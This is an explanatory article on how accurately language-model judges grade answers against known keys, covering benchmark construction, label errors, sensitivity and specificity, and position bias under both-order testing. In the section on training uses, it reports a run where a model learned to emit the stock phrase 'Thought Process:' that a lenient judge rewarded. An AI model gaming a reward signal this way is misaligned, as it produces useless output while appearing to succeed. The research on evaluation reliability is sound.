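# How accurately language models judge answers when the correct answer is known, and how presentation order affects them

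## What a judge model does and what a known answer adds

A judge model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade answers that usually come from other language models. Developers use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to rank and train models, so it matters how often the verdicts are right. For many questions, researchers can check the verdicts against a correct answer established without the judge. For example, an arithmetic problem has a solution, a program passes or fails its tests, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects a formal proof.

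### A prompt and a verdict

The instructions to a judge model can be only a few lines long. One prompt tested in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test set for judge models, states the task of picking the better of two outputs, gives the question and both answers, and ends with "Which is better, Output (a) or Output (b)?" The model may not explain its choice or declare a tie, so its whole reply is one of the two labels.

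Longer prompts also have the judge model give its reasons, which can show where it went wrong. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a school arithmetic problem about a man buying books: five at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. They also gave it two answers to compare, the first with a total of $115 and the second with $295. They told GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge, explain itself briefly, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. GPT-4 calculated the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 instead of $280 and declared the second answer correct. When given the same problem without the two answers, GPT-4 got $280. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answers in the prompt had misled it.

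### Two formats, with and without the key

The bookshop verdict is a case of pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers to one question and says which is better. In single-answer marking, the judge sees one answer. Zheng and colleagues had it give a score from 1 to 10, but where a known answer exists, the natural mark is correct or incorrect. The number of pairings rises quickly as models are added, from 15 per question for six models to 435 for thirty. Single-answer marking avoids this, though Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers and that its scores may shift more when the judge model changes. A pairwise verdict is also only relative. Both answers about the books were wrong, so the judge could defensibly have called the second one better, but not correct.

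Either format can be used with or without the answer key in the prompt. If the key is included, the judge has to recognise whether two expressions are equivalent. Otherwise, it has to know the answer or work it out, and then avoid being swayed by a confident wrong solution earlier in the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weaker models. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 verdicts. When told to solve the problem first, it did so in 6, and in many cases it repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and its solution was pasted into the judging prompt as a reference. The sample is small, and the reference was GPT-4's own solution rather than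 a known correct answer. Most of the drop came from the instruction to solve the problem first, while the candidates' answers were still in view, so hiding those answers can explain only the further drop from 6 to 3. Because the results varied this much with the prompt, a judge's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained.

### Why a model grades when a key exists

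If the answer is known, a simple program could compare it with what the model wrote, and many do. But free-form answers seldom match a key character for character. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Tan and colleagues asked a model to repeat the letter of its chosen option five times. It picked the right option but typed "IIIIi", with the last letter in lower case. The matching program found no answer, but a small language model with the key in its prompt marked the response correct.

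Huang and colleagues measured the damage on mathematics questions with three popular matching programs. Over 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were right, but they rejected on average 14% of the right ones, and 22% on the hardest of the four question sets. The losses grew as the models writing the answers got stronger. (GPT-4o supplied the labels for this test with the target answers in its prompt; on a sample of 1,000 its labels matched human ones almost perfectly.)

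Some of these errors can be fixed without a language model. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was certainly an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one common configuration, 93% of the failures were due to spaces and punctuation. For example, the program accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added. A few lines of code would fix these failures, but not those caused by paraphrases, changes of unit, or lists arranged differently. In one case from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the key was a list of ten whole numbers and the model gave the same ten in two groups of five. Two of three matching programs rejected the answer, while OpenAI's o3 model accepted it.

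The gap looks wider outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini had judged correct, rule-based matching accepted 22.2% and a language model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Gemini is itself a judge model, so some of those answers were presumably wrong, and the figures measure agreement with Gemini more than accuracy.

Flexibility can also lead a model to accept wrong answers. The o3 model that accepted the regrouped list gave credit for sets that were only partly right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that matching rules mostly fail by rejecting right answers and language models mostly by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions on both sides. They cite one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where the rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted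 no wrong ones. The language model did worse on both measures, rejecting 16.2% of right answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones. Huang and colleagues combine the two methods by applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a model.

A second reason to have a model grade questions that already have a key is to find out how good the judge is before relying on it for questions that have no key. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes running the judge on examples with known labels, estimating its two error rates, and using those rates when it grades other models. The paper adds the condition that the error rates stay the same in both settings, but they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without a key that caught 68% of wrong answers written by a weak model and 17% of those written by a strong one.

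### What the verdicts are for

Judge models were first used to score other models. A developer runs a model on a few hundred questions, has a judge mark the answers or compare them with a rival model's, and publishes the share marked correct or the share of comparisons won. Companies also score their own products this way. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) mention hundreds of documented deployments.

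The other main use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to improve reasoning, a model answers the same question several times and a checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The checker may be a matching program, a set of software tests or a judge model. Huang and colleagues found that adding a small judge model after a rule-based checker raised the trained model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter.

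(Judges have lesser jobs too. Tan and colleagues mention picking the best of several candidate answers, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the building of datasets.)

A mistaken verdict in scoring makes a published number wrong, while in training the model learns from it. If the judge reliably gives a 1 to a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will produce more answers of that kind. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the judge tended to approve any answer that began with a stock phrase of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:" and nothing useful.

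### Preference and correctness

The practice took its present form and its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, for which no answer key could exist, so they compared the judge's verdicts with people's. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers to them. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 85% of the MT-Bench votes, and the graders agreed with each other on 81%. With those cases included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

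That result persuaded many people that judge models were good enough, although the same paper recorded that judges could favour an answer for its place in the prompt or for its length. The test was fair for predicting what users will like, but user preference is a poor standard for a hard question with a definite answer, because the people voting may not know the answer either.

Tan and colleagues rank three criteria for judging answers. An answer should first follow the instruction and then be correct, and style should decide only between answers that do both. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", they would rank "Madrid" first, however plainly it is put. "Barcelona" comes second because it is false but at least attempts the question, and "1+1=2" comes last because it is true but doesn't attempt it. Human voters mostly follow this order on easy questions. On hard ones, under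 time pressure, they may pick the answer that seems more plausible or is simply longer, which puts style ahead of correctness. When that happens, a judge model that agrees with them gets credit for making the same error.

The human votes in Zheng and colleagues' study were less firm than the agreement figures suggest. When a grader's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's explanation. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained something the graders had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive. An answer key could help settle which, but the votes alone are not enough.

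Norman and colleagues later ran the same 21 judges on both kinds of test. On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the human votes, a range so narrow that it hardly separates a small, cheap model from the best available. On JudgeBench, where the label records which answer is correct, they scored from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o scored 83.2% on MT-Bench and 66.7% on JudgeBench. The kind of label does not account for the whole difference, because JudgeBench's questions are also harder, and GPT-4o was at a particular disadvantage because it wrote the answers being compared. Even so, a judge's agreement with human votes is a weak guide to whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

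### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

A judge that marks single answers can reject correct ones or accept incorrect ones, so measuring its accuracy against known answers takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. The base rate is the share of answers in the test set that are correct, and it does not depend on the judge.

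Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with an example judge whose sensitivity is 90% and whose specificity is 70%. On 200 answers, half of them correct, its verdicts would on average fall out like this:

| | Judge marks correct | Judge marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |
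| All answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge is right on 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%. It accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones, so someone who sees only its verdicts will report that the model under test scored 60% (120 of 200), when its true score is 50%.

How far the reported score is off, and in which direction, depends on the base rate:

reported score = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

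This judge would give a score of 36% to a weak model that is right 10% of the time and 84% to a strong one that is right 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel at a true score of 75%; the judge's score is too high below that point and too low above it. Differences between models also shrink. If one model is right on 50% of questions and another on 60%, the judge scores them at 60% and 66%, which reduces a ten-point lead to six. The judge's own accuracy also depends on the test set, rising from 72% on the weak model's answers to 88% on the strong one's, although the judge is the same.

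## How test items with a known right answer are made

To measure how often a judge model picks the right answer, researchers need pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and they must know which is which without asking a judge. Writing such pairs by hand is slow. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues made them from existing exam questions.

### From exam question to pair

The process starts with questions that already have an answer key. For general knowledge, the source was MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each discipline and had GPT-4o answer each one five times, which produced 7,000 answers. A program compared each answer with the key. The researchers then discarded the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time, which left 347 of the 1,400.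 From these they took 11 pairs per discipline, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

The other subjects went through the same steps:

| Subject | Source of the questions | What decides right or wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | Answer key | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, which adds new questions monthly | Answer key | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench, including competition problems | Answer key | 56 |
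| Coding | LiveCodeBench, from programming contests | Test programs | 42 |
| Total | | | 350 |

JudgeBench leaves out questions that GPT-4o always solved or never solved. This is meant to make the test hard, on the theory that a model that solves a problem only some of the time will also struggle to tell its good solutions from its bad ones. It also makes the test's range of difficulty depend on what one model from 2024 could do.

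### A second grader for format errors

The matching program is a weak point, as the correct but mistyped answer "IIIIi" to a question about jaw muscles showed. If this response had gone into a pair as the wrong answer, both answers would have named the same muscle. A judge could have picked the "right" one by spotting the lower-case letter, without knowing any anatomy.

To prevent this, Tan and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the response and the answer key, and asked it whether the response was correct regardless of format. They dropped every response where the model and the program disagreed. The two agreed on 97.7% of the knowledge answers, so the check removed about 160 of the 7,000. They checked the disagreements by hand and found that format errors had caused them.

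Faulty grading can be a much bigger problem than faulty answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a review of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. OpenAI's o1 model did the first pass, and people checked its findings. About 30 questions were invalid, of which about 28 had grading problems, one had a wrong key, and one was ambiguous.

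### One author for both answers

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong answer, although taking them from two different models would have been simpler. They did this because a weaker model's mistakes may be easy to spot, and because models differ in style, which a judge could go by instead of checking the content. A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. When both answers come from the same model, a preference for one model's writing can't decide the verdict.

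The right and wrong answers are also nearly equal in average length, at 562 and 561 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the longer answer doesn't generally tend to be the right one. The averages don't show how much the two answers in a pair differ in length, and length could still sway individual verdicts.

The drawback is that the test is unfair to GPT-4o, since it consists of questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the author. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. (A pair counts only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders, so 44.8% is not worse than guessing.)

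Claude's drop of 19.5 points could mean that Claude's pairs are harder for every model, or that a model is especially bad at judging its own answers. GPT-4o's scores suggest that both are true. It did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's pairs are probably harder. But its score fell much less than Claude's did, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Claude's drop.

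A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose that Claude's pairs are harder by *d* points for both judges, and that judging its own answers costs either model *s* points. Then:

Claude's drop: *d* + *s* = 19.5
GPT-4o's drop: *d* − *s* = 2.7

This gives *d* = 11.1 and *s* = 8.4, so a little over half of Claude's drop would come from harder pairs. The estimate depends on both judges being affected equally, which nobody has checked, and with so few pairs either number could be off by around six points. Claude's set also has a larger share of knowledge questions, but adjusting for that changes the scores by only about a point. Claude gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 233 of its 1,400 knowledge questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o. Its pairs therefore come from a smaller group of questions that even a more consistent model sometimes got wrong, which fits with the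 pairs being harder.

The 8.4-point penalty could come from the selection of questions rather than from blind spots, where a judge repeats the mistake it made as author. The selection keeps questions on which the author is unreliable, and that model may judge those questions poorly no matter whose answers it compares. A cleaner experiment would have Claude judge another model's answers to the questions that Claude answers inconsistently.

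Among judges that wrote neither set, the gaps between models were similar on both, so the choice of which model writes a set seems to affect mainly that model's own results as a judge. Another option is to use answers from several models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) took answers to MMLU-Pro and four other automatically gradable tests from four models and gives separate results for each model's answers.

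### Labels from other sources

Researchers can also establish which answer is better without an answer key. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. They took 100 of the pairs from existing collections of human preferences, correcting or discarding any without an objectively better answer, and designed the other 319 to mislead the judge.

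The largest group of misleading pairs, 134 in total, starts from two similar instructions. A weak model's answer to the first instruction serves as the right answer. The wrong answer is an existing response to the second instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. It tends to be more polished, but it answers a different request. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. For 47, GPT-4 directly wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect. The researchers made the remaining 46 pairs by hand.

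Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on the automatically made candidates, with the answers in both orders, and dropped those for which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining candidates themselves. On a sample of 80 pairs, two of the researchers who had not built the set agreed 94% of the time.

JudgeBench is designed to remove differences in style, whereas in LLMBar the wrong answer often has the better style. A low score on LLMBar therefore suggests that polish distracts the judge, while a low score on JudgeBench suggests that the judge can't follow the subject matter. LLMBar is also biased against one model, ChatGPT, because its filter kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT. Zeng and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage in judging the 47 answers it wrote. The opposite happened to Claude, but the tasks were different,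 because Claude was trying to answer correctly and failed, while GPT-4 was told to write a flawed answer.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a larger set, assembled mostly from earlier ones. It tests reward models, which give each answer a number that is used as feedback in training. Its four main sections have 2,985 pairs, including all 419 from LLMBar. The reasoning section is the most similar to JudgeBench. It has 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs in six programming languages, and 447 mathematics pairs, each with a human-written solution and a model's incorrect one. A judge might do well on the mathematics pairs just by recognising human writing.

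*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In all but one section, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, down from 50% in the original RewardBench. The source of the labels varies by section. Programs check whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". In mathematics, a majority vote proposes the labels and people verify every item. For factual accuracy, two language models judge each answer independently, and a label stands only if they agree. These factual labels are not known answers in the sense used here, because if both models make the same mistake, it enters the answer key and a judge that makes it too gets credit.

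Single-answer marking needs individual statements that are known to be true or false. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) takes two factual question sets, attaches an answer to each question, and has a model mark the combination true or false. Statements can also be generated from data. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), a language model writes claims based on tables of figures, so the claims should be true. Two other models then checked them, and for 16% of the claims, at least one model failed to confirm the claim. Many of the disputes were about rounding, which the researchers had allowed so that the claims would read naturally, so whether a claim counts as true can depend on how exact it has to be.

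### Wrong labels

All of these methods produce some wrong labels, and the widest audit of them comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on seven test sets, including JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. For each item, the audit fits a curve to the models' results:

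P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is a model's overall ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the match rate changes with ability. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The match rate starts near *c* for the weakest models and approaches *d* for the strongest. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if *d* = 0 fitted better.

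Land and Bikel flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. GPT-5.4 judged the label to be wrong or a matter of taste in 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. It did so by weighing other models' arguments for and against each label, so these percentages also depend on a judge model. The method also can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard question on which the strong models all make the same mistake. It flagged 6 of 165 questions in GPQA, a science test that experts had checked and that Land and Bikel treated as free of errors.

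In JudgeBench, the method flagged 21 of the 241 pairs in the analysis, including 14 of the 97 knowledge pairs. Land and Bikel checked the 12 with the strongest signal by hand. One question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct length is 209.1 metres, but the answer key gives 198.7. The error arose when MMLU-Pro's makers turned the problem into a ten-option question, and it carried over into JudgeBench. GPT-4o's two answers were 198.7 and 202.7, which are both wrong, but a judge gets a point for picking 198.7.

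The second grader also missed some format errors. In one mathematics pair, both responses reach the correct total of 14, which is option E. One leaves out the letter and the other types eight Es instead of five, and JudgeBench counts only the first as right. In a puzzle about cutting up triangles, both responses give the correct answer, 4, but one ends with the words "bold 4", echoing the instruction to put the answer in bold. GPT-4o-mini read the answer as "bold". In a coding pair, the program marked wrong failed because it used a library that the test environment didn't have.

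JudgeBench's selection method probably makes wrong or disputable answer keys more common. It drops a good question if GPT-4o always answers it correctly, while a question with a bad key is more likely to produce mixed results and be kept. This may partly explain why 14% of the knowledge pairs were flagged.

Labels based on test programs or construction rules can also be wrong. The audit flagged under 1% of RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, but one of those includes a function that rounds down when it should round to the nearest whole number, a bug the unit tests missed. The audit flagged 21% of the RewardBench 2 section where programs check whether answers follow instructions. One prompt in that section required at least ten palindromes, but the answer labeled right had only seven valid ones.

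In LLMBar, an answer labelled wrong because it was written for a neighbouring instruction may still be a good answer to the original. In one item, the user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The answer labelled wrong, probably written for a question about warping, gives specific and useful advice, while the answer labelled right says little more than to use suitable settings.

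Human preference labels are harder still to audit. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of a test set that Anthropic built from human choices between answers. An automatic search flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38. The error count therefore varies fivefold with the level of agreement required.

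Wrong labels matter little when a judge scores 60%, but they limit what can be learned from scores near 100%. The 12 JudgeBench pairs that Land and Bikel reviewed are 5% of those in their analysis. The best judge in Norman and colleagues' comparison scored 96% on JudgeBench, so wrong labels may account for most of its apparent error. A judge can also score higher by agreeing with wrong labels. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong on the preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers, perhaps because it had trained on data that overlapped with the tests.

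### How many pairs are enough

Small test sets also leave room for luck. If the pairs are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for a judge with accuracy *p* on *n* pairs is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a judge that is right half the time, this formula gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points either way on all 350 JudgeBench pairs and 15.1 points on the 42 coding pairs. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margins are 4.2 and 12.1 points. Each coding pair changes the coding score by 2.4 points. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%, but a judge that gets all 42 coding pairs right could still plausibly have a true error rate of 7%.

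Comparing two judges on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, because only the pairs that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If 70 of the 350 pairs are like this, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, compared with 7.4 if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples.

Tan and colleagues tested whether their set was large enough by expanding the knowledge section from 154 pairs to 770. The ranking of six judges stayed the same, although individual scores changed by up to 4.3 points. Changes of that size are unsurprising because the margin of error on 154 pairs is 7.9 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 pairs, and if they were made from the same sources by the same process, about the same share would have bad labels.

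## How accuracy is scored when each pair is shown in both orders

Adding more pairs makes a score less dependent on luck but doesn't remove the effect of answer order. A judge that leans towards the first answer scores too high if the right answer comes first and too low if it comes second. Researchers therefore usually run a both-orders test, in which the judge sees every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. They can combine the two verdicts for each pair into a score in several ways.

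### Four outcomes for each pair

If the judge can't declare a tie, each pair has one of four outcomes. The last column gives made-up results for 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Right answer shown first | Right answer shown second | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice (*c*) | Judge is right | Judge is right | 60 |
| Wrong twice (*w*) | Judge is wrong | Judge is wrong | 10 |
| First slot twice (*f*) | Judge is right | Judge is wrong | 25 |
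| Second slot twice (*s*) | Judge is wrong | Judge is right | 5 |

With the four outcomes written as shares of all pairs, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | *c* + (*f* + *s*) / 2 | 75% |
| Consistent accuracy | *c* | 60% |
| Flip rate | *f* + *s* | 30% |
| Directional position bias | (*f* − *s*) / 2 | 10 points towards the first answer |
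| Accuracy if the right answer always comes first | *c* + *f* | 85% |
| Accuracy if the right answer always comes second | *c* + *s* | 65% |

Mean accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. When the judge picks the same slot in both orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the pair gets half credit. The bias formula is based on how often the judge picks the first slot. When the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, it picks each slot once, so the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot is (*c* + *w*)/2 + *f*, which equals 1/2 + (*f* − *s*)/2. In the example, that is 60%.

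Consistent accuracy equals mean accuracy minus half the flip rate. A judge with a mean accuracy of 75% can therefore have a consistent accuracy from 50% to 75%.

A judge can flip often and still have no directional bias when *f* and *s* cancel out. If the 30 flips in the example were split 15 and 15, the bias would be zero and the judge would score 75% whichever slot held the right answer, but its choice would still depend on the order in 30 of the 100 pairs.

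This happens with real judges. Tan and colleagues report enough about two judges from the company Skywork, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to work out all four outcomes on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. (This assumes that "A" in their counts means the first slot.)

| | 8-billion judge | 70-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 187 | 201 |
| Wrong twice | 97 | 85 |
| First slot twice | 31 | 52 |
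| Second slot twice | 35 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Consistent accuracy | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| Flip rate | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Directional bias towards the first answer | −0.6 points | 5.7 points |
| Accuracy, right answer always first | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy, right answer always second | 63.4% | 60.9% |

The two judges change their verdicts about equally often when the order is swapped, but only the larger one clearly favors one position. Showing each pair in only one order could therefore mislead a researcher about which judge is better. The larger judge would score 10 points higher than the smaller one if the right answer always came first, but 2.5 points lower if it always came second.

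### What guessing scores

A score means little without knowing what a judge could get by guessing, and that depends on how it guesses:

| Type of guesser | *c* | *w* | *f* | *s* | Mean accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses once per pair and sticks to it | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

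A judge that flips a coin each time is right in both orders on a quarter of the pairs on average, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A judge that always picks the answer that comes first alphabetically uses no knowledge of the subject, but it makes the same choice in both orders.

All three guessers have a mean accuracy of 50%, but their consistent accuracy ranges from 0% to 50%. Tan and colleagues score judges by consistent accuracy, with an allowance for ties, but compare the results with a "random" baseline of 50%, which fits only the guesser that sticks to its choice. They conclude that GPT-4o, at 50.9% with the short prompt, does no better than random guessing. But a coin-flipper would get only about 25%. GPT-4o's mean accuracy could be anywhere from 50.9%, if its verdict never changed with the order, to 75.4%, if its verdict changed on every pair it didn't get right in both orders. Norman and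 colleagues found an accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o, using one verdict per pair and a different prompt. That falls within this range and suggests that GPT-4o was doing more than guessing.

The same baseline makes models trained specially for judging look worse than they are. Eight of the ten that Tan and colleagues tested scored from 13% to 40%, which they describe as significantly below random. Five scored clearly above the 25% expected from coin-flipping, two scored close to it, and only PandaLM scored well below it.

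The 50% baseline applies to reward models because they score each answer separately, so swapping the answers can't normally change which one wins. Comparing them with pairwise judges on consistent accuracy is therefore misleading. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally outperform judges. On JudgeBench, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, while the Skywork judge of the same size had a consistent accuracy of 53.4%. But the judge's mean accuracy was 62.9%, so the whole difference between these two models comes from the judge changing its verdict when the answers were swapped.

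A judge can also be almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a model that turns text into lists of numbers and picks the answer whose numbers best match the question's. Swapping the order of the answers changed its choice in only 0.02% of cases, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.5%, which is statistically no different from chance. Its consistent accuracy would also be about 47.5%, well above the 25% baseline for random guesses made separately in each order, even though the model showed no ability to identify the correct answers.

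Comparing *c* with *w* avoids the problem. Mean accuracy equals 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2, so a judge beats guessing on average only if it is right twice more often than it is wrong twice. The smaller Skywork judge does, with 187 pairs right twice and 97 wrong twice. A judge can beat guessing on average even if its consistent accuracy is below 25%. For example, a judge that recognises the right answer in both orders on 20% of pairs, and picks the first slot both times on the other 80%, has a mean accuracy of 60%.

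A low consistent accuracy is hard to interpret without *w* or the flip rate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on pairs of right and wrong answers before training them as judges. Their consistent accuracy ranged from 26% to 41%. The lowest scores, all from Ministral-8B on college-level questions, were within about two points of the 25% expected from random guessing. Those scores could come from guessing, or from a model that knew some of the answers but strongly favoured one slot.

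A judge that picks at random will flip on half its pairs without preferring either position, so a flip doesn't prove that the order caused it. Repeating the test in the same order shows how much a judge varies by chance. *Language Model Council* (2024) had each judge compare a pair ten times in each order, then checked all 100 combinations of one verdict from each order for consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses "flip rate" for variation across repeated trials, so its figures aren't comparable with flip rates measured by swapping the answers.

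### Ties and unreadable verdicts

Many judges can also declare a tie. When one answer is right and the other wrong, a tie is never the correct verdict, but it isn't the same as choosing the wrong answer either. Tan and colleagues count a pair as right if the judge picks the right answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Two ties count as wrong. Another option is to give each tie half a point, which extends mean accuracy to judges that can tie. The two rules can give very different scores:

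| Two verdicts on a pair | JudgeBench score | Score with half a point per tie |
|---|---|---|
| Right and right | 1 | 1 |
| Right and tie | 1 | 3/4 |
| Right and wrong | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tie and tie | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wrong and tie | 0 | 1/4 |
| Wrong and wrong | 0 | 0 |

JudgeBench's rule also changes what a guesser can expect. If a guesser declares a tie with probability *t* and otherwise flips a coin, its expected score is:

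(1 − *t*)(1 + 3*t*) / 4

A judge that guesses afresh for each verdict scores 25% on average if it never declares a tie. Its average score peaks at 33.3%, when a third of its verdicts are ties, and falls to zero when all of them are. Such a judge therefore can't reach the 50% baseline on average.

PandaLM shows how much ties can lower a score. Of its 700 judgments, 479 were ties and 62 were unreadable, which left 159 in which it picked an answer. A pair counts as correct only if at least one of its two judgments is correct, so PandaLM could have scored at most 45% even if all 159 had been right. It scored 13%, but this mostly reflects how rarely it picked an answer and is a poor measure of how good its picks were. PandaLM was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

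Different failures can produce almost the same score. Tan and colleagues tested the small model Mistral-7B with two prompts. With the short prompt, which doesn't allow ties, it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%. With a longer prompt that allows ties, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports wins for the right answer, wins for the wrong answer and ties separately. It also interprets ties according to the kind of pair. A tie is the desired verdict when two answers differ only in presentation, but it is a missed difference when one answer is moderately better. Counting every tie as a disagreement can make a cautious judge look unreliable. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a test of AI systems for materials and battery research, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 40% of comparisons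 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60%, but Pro often declared ties and rarely made a strong judgment that contradicted the ranking.

Ties complicate flip rates too, because a judge may prefer an answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sort the results into four categories:

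| Category | Two verdicts on a pair |
|---|---|
| Consistent winner | Same answer preferred in both orders |
| Strict reversal | Same slot picked in both orders |
| Tie/preference disagreement | Tie in one order, a preference in the other |
| Stable abstention | Tie in both orders |

Total order disagreement is the sum of strict reversals and cases where one order gives a tie and the other a preference. The pairs are summaries of news articles with no known right answer, so a consistent winner may be the better or the worse summary. With a known answer, the pairs with a consistent winner could be divided into those judged correctly in both orders and those judged incorrectly in both.

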